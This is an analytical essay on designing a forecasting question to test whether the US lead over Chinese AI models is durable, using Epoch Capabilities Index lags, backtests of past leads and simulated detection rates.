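Nobody can test a claim that a lead is durable unless the people making the claim say in advance what would prove them wrong. Forecasting questions are a good model because they have to specify what counts as a yes and who decides. Forecasters have already written several about China's position in AI, but these don't cover whether a lag will persist.

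### Existing forecasting questions

The forecasting site Metaculus (2023) came closest to the right form. It asked how many months would pass after a Western developer trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, about five times GPT-4's total, before a Chinese developer did the same. The median answer from 14 forecasters was 11.6 months, and they saw about a one-in-four chance that the lag would exceed 16 months.

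This question is weak because it measures training compute, an unreliable guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released 14 months later, took only about a tenth of the question's threshold. The question could therefore show a lag of years between two countries whose models are months apart in capability.

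State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will take first place on a major leaderboard, such as Arena or Artificial Analysis. The result has to cover broad capability, survive routine updates and be strong enough to change how practitioners see the field. People could easily disagree about the last condition, and the choice of leaderboard matters a lot, since Kimi K3 was much closer to the top on Artificial Analysis than on the ECI. If the prediction failed, we would also learn little about durability, because the lag could be one month or three years.

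The forecasting group Sentinel reported an average forecast of 15 December 2026 for a model, apparently a Chinese one, to reach the level of Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of May 2026 to May 2028. That would be a lag of about eight months from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, with a range of one to 26 months. A reader asked whether this forecast and another one had used the same threshold for "Mythos-level", which would have been clear if the threshold had been a numerical score.

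Two questions on the betting site Manifold illustrate practical risks. Commenters on *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* pointed out that the answer depended on whether Epoch AI would test a Chinese model at all, so the question could resolve "no" even if a good enough model existed. The rules for *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* account for changes to the index by using the latest official scores at the end of the year. But they also let the resolver adjust those scores "as deemed appropriate", so traders can't be sure how the question will be resolved.

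### The written test

A better question would be:

> By 31 December 2029, will three successive generations of American AI models, starting with GPT-6 Astra or a later model, each have gone at least 18 months without a Chinese model matching them?

These rules settle the details:

| Choice | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Compare the best models from companies based in the United States and in China, even if a company copied or stole its model. | A country can stay ahead when its individual companies don't, and a stolen model is as capable as the original. |
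| Index and edition | Use the general ECI, and take both models' scores from the edition online 90 days after the newer one's release. | Scores from different editions are on different scales, and the earliest scores rest on few benchmarks. |
| Lag | Count from the American model's release to the release of the first Chinese model that matches it. | Anyone can check two release dates. |
| Tolerance | A match requires a score at least as high, with no allowance for near misses. | A one-point tolerance once shortened China's lag by three months. |
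| Generation | A new generation starts with the first American model that is eight points better than the last generation's and at least six months newer. | Product names are a poor guide to capability, and the six months make it harder for one invention to count twice. |
| Readings | Three generations in a row must pass. | A single long lag may be luck. |
| Unreleased models | A model counts once any customer can buy or download it. | Outsiders can't check a model that its developer keeps private. |
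| Second measure | A generation also fails if CAISI rates a Chinese model at least as highly within the 18 months. | CAISI uses non-public tests, and an American agency has little reason to overrate Chinese models. |
| Missing scores | If Epoch AI hasn't scored a leading Chinese model after 90 days, CAISI's rating decides. | A lead shouldn't pass because nobody ran the tests. |
| Reset | A match within 18 months returns the count to zero, and it restarts with the oldest generation still unmatched. | A lead that a follower has just closed must prove itself again. |
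| Closing date | The answer is "no" if three generations have not passed by 31 December 2029. | At the recent pace, this leaves time for one restart. |

The rule about editions matters because each refit of the index shifts scores slightly, and Epoch AI may also change the two models that fix the scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a larger change from 4 November 2026, when the index moved to a Bayesian model that allows direct comparisons between models. If a match compared scores from before and after that date, the change of method could decide the result.

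The case for a second measure is also strong, because the gap between the United States and China varies almost fivefold depending on the metric, according to the research programme SPAR. SPAR also found that developers report scores averaging five percentage points higher than independent testers do, with no significant difference between the two countries. Self-reported results from either country's developers are therefore not good enough for this purpose. Giving CAISI a veto makes the test stricter, so some real leads will fail it.

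The threshold stays at 18 months even if progress speeds up. Officials who decide to revise it can open a new question and leave the old one running, so everyone can see both results.

At 14 points a year, the next two generations would begin around the end of March and October 2027, and the third result would come in April 2029. If a Chinese model matched GPT-6 Astra early but not its successor, a new count of three could finish in November 2029.

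### How the test would have judged past leads

Applied to the American record since GPT-4, the definition of a generation picks out four models. The scores come from Epoch AI and other recent editions of the index:

| Generation | Released | Points above the last | Months until a Chinese match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 14 | Fail |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 11 | 4 | Fail |
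| o3 | April 2025 | 10 | 9 | Fail |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 9 | 5, if Kimi K3 matches it | Too close to call |

The count stays at zero. Kimi K3's estimated score is within half a point of GPT-5.3 Codex's, so a small revision could put K3 above or below it.

The eight-point step that defines a new generation is arbitrary, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed it by a hundredth of a point in the scores that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the frontier's trend. Counting it as a new generation would not have changed the result, because a Chinese model passed it after four months.

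Simpler rules would have given different answers. The next table shows whether each rule would have called a lead durable. For open-weight models, the table uses the 17 months that Cloutier and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first open model to pass it.

| Rule | GPT-4 over other companies | United States over China | Closed over open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lag above 12 months | No, by two weeks | Yes, in March 2024 | Yes, in March 2024 |
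| One lag above 18 months | No | No | No, by just over a month |
| Two generations above 12 months | No | No | No |
| Three generations above 18 months | No | No | No |

Only the rule that requires a single lag above 12 months would have produced false alarms in 2024, because both leads it classified as durable soon shrank.

Two of the other answers depend on details of the wording. If the test had counted GPT-4's lead from the end of training, the lead would have reached 18 months in early February 2024, three weeks before Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended it. The rule requiring one lag above 18 months would then have given a false alarm too. Without the six-month minimum, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 could have counted as two generations, since Epoch AI scores them nine points apart. Both came out in March 2023, and no open model passed either for 16 months, so the rule requiring two generations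 above 12 months would also have been met.

The stricter rules avoided false alarms, but they never fired at all, and a smoke detector without a battery has the same record. To see whether the rules can detect anything, one has to try them on invented leads. Suppose a lead has a constant true lag, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3.5 months. These are the chances that each rule fires within three generations:

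| True lag | One above 12 | One above 18 | Two in a row above 12 | Three above 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21% | 0.3% | 1% | 0% |
| 14 months | 98% | 33% | 66% | 0.2% |
| 20 months | 100% | 98% | 99% | 37% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The test would miss almost two-thirds of leads with a true lag of 20 months. It would miss fewer if successive measurements had correlated errors, because a lead that passed once would then be more likely to pass all three times, but even with identical errors it would miss more than a quarter. So a "no" is strong evidence against a three-year lead but weak evidence against one only slightly longer than the threshold.

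Two generations in a row with lags above 12 months would be a useful early warning. This rule is rarely triggered by a lag of seven months and almost always by one of 20. It would also have been triggered for Intel in April 2013, if we count its new transistor material of 2007 and its FinFETs of 2012 as successive generations. Intel's lead in chip manufacturing lasted about five more years, which is long enough to matter but suggests caution about calling such a lead "durable".

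### Where the American lead stands now

By this standard, nobody has shown that the American lead is durable. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 when it came out in September 2026. If China had been 18 months behind then, its best model would have been at the American level of March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the top score from o1's 142.7 to 144.6. But Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had already reached 153.2 in May, and scaling01 put Kimi K3 at 155.5 in July, so China was less than 18 months behind.

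The lead of closed models over open ones fails the test by the same margin, because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model. Even GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model Epoch AI had scored by June, had 152.7 points, at least eight more than an 18-month lag would allow.

GPT-6 Astra was about 11.5 points above Kimi K3, or ten months of progress at 14 points a year. This figure is rough because the two scores come from different editions and one is a blogger's estimate. Chinese developers have released more models since K3, including GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. In late November, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months, according to Ahmed.

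An upper limit on the lag is easier to establish. Kimi K3's estimated score is above that of every American record-holder up to December 2025, so the oldest one still unmatched dates from February 2026 at the earliest. In late November 2026, the lag could therefore be at most nine and a half months. Even if Chinese developers never improved on K3, the first 18-month lag could not appear before August 2027, or June 2027 if K3's true score is at the bottom of its 90% interval.

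None of this means that the United States has lost its lead. In mid-November Epoch AI reported testing Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on real work from its staff. These are apparently the two highest-scoring models on the ECI, and neither met Epoch's standard for employees.

How likely is the test to pass? None of the nine completed lags reached 18 months. The rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives the next lag a probability of

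$$\frac{0+1}{9+2} \approx 9\%$$

Applying the formula three times gives about a 0.3% chance of three successes in a row. If a single cause decided all three results, the chance would stay at 9%. The new restrictions on chips and distillation make a shared cause more plausible than before, so 2% or 3% seems a fair starting forecast.

### What partial results should do to the forecast

A lag that rises from six and a half months to nine should change the forecast very little, because such a rise is within measurement error and has a precedent. A steady rise over several releases would be more informative. If the leader gains *v* points a year and the follower gains *w*, the lag grows each month by

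$$1-\frac{w}{v}$$

months. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and Z.ai, the fastest Chinese developer, 16.2. If those trends continued, the lag would grow by about a third of a month each month and would go from six and a half months to 18 in August 2029.

The first American model to stay unmatched for 18 months would then come out around February 2028, too late for three generations to pass before the question closes. Even this forecast may be too favourable to the American side, because both trends are based on short records and Anthropic's trend falls to 18.1 points a year if Mythos Preview is excluded.

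A measured lag above 12 months would deserve a much bigger response. With the measurement errors assumed above, the chance of such a reading is 8% if the true lag is seven months, 72% if it is 14, and 99% if it is 20. The reading would therefore be good evidence that the lag was no longer seven months, but it would barely help distinguish 14 months from 20.

Suppose a forecaster starts with an 85% probability that the true lag is seven months, 10% that it is 14 and 5% that it is 20. One reading above 12 months changes these probabilities to 35%, 38% and 27%. The resulting 65% chance that the lag is 14 or 20 months is enough to justify preparing for a long lead, though a government that wants 80% confidence should wait for more readings.

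A large lead in one domain needs more care, because it may belong to one model rather than to a country. *DAYJOB*, from the data company Surge AI, tests AI agents on tax work. The highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 pass 1.2% and none. But other American models also score well below Claude. GPT-6 Astra passes 4.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passes 0.8%, slightly less than DeepSeek's model.

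An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria, so a model that nearly finishes every task can still score zero. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks distinguish models poorly when scores are close to 0%. These scores also don't give a lag in months, because that would require knowing when an American model first did as well as the Chinese models do now. They are a reason to look more closely at professional work, but they should barely change a forecast about the general lead.

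Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Anyone who checks all three and the general index is more likely to find a long lead somewhere by chance. If each had a 5% chance of a false pass and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be 19%. The cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that the general one leaves out, so a government that mainly cares about cyber defence should choose that index before seeing the results and write a separate question for it.
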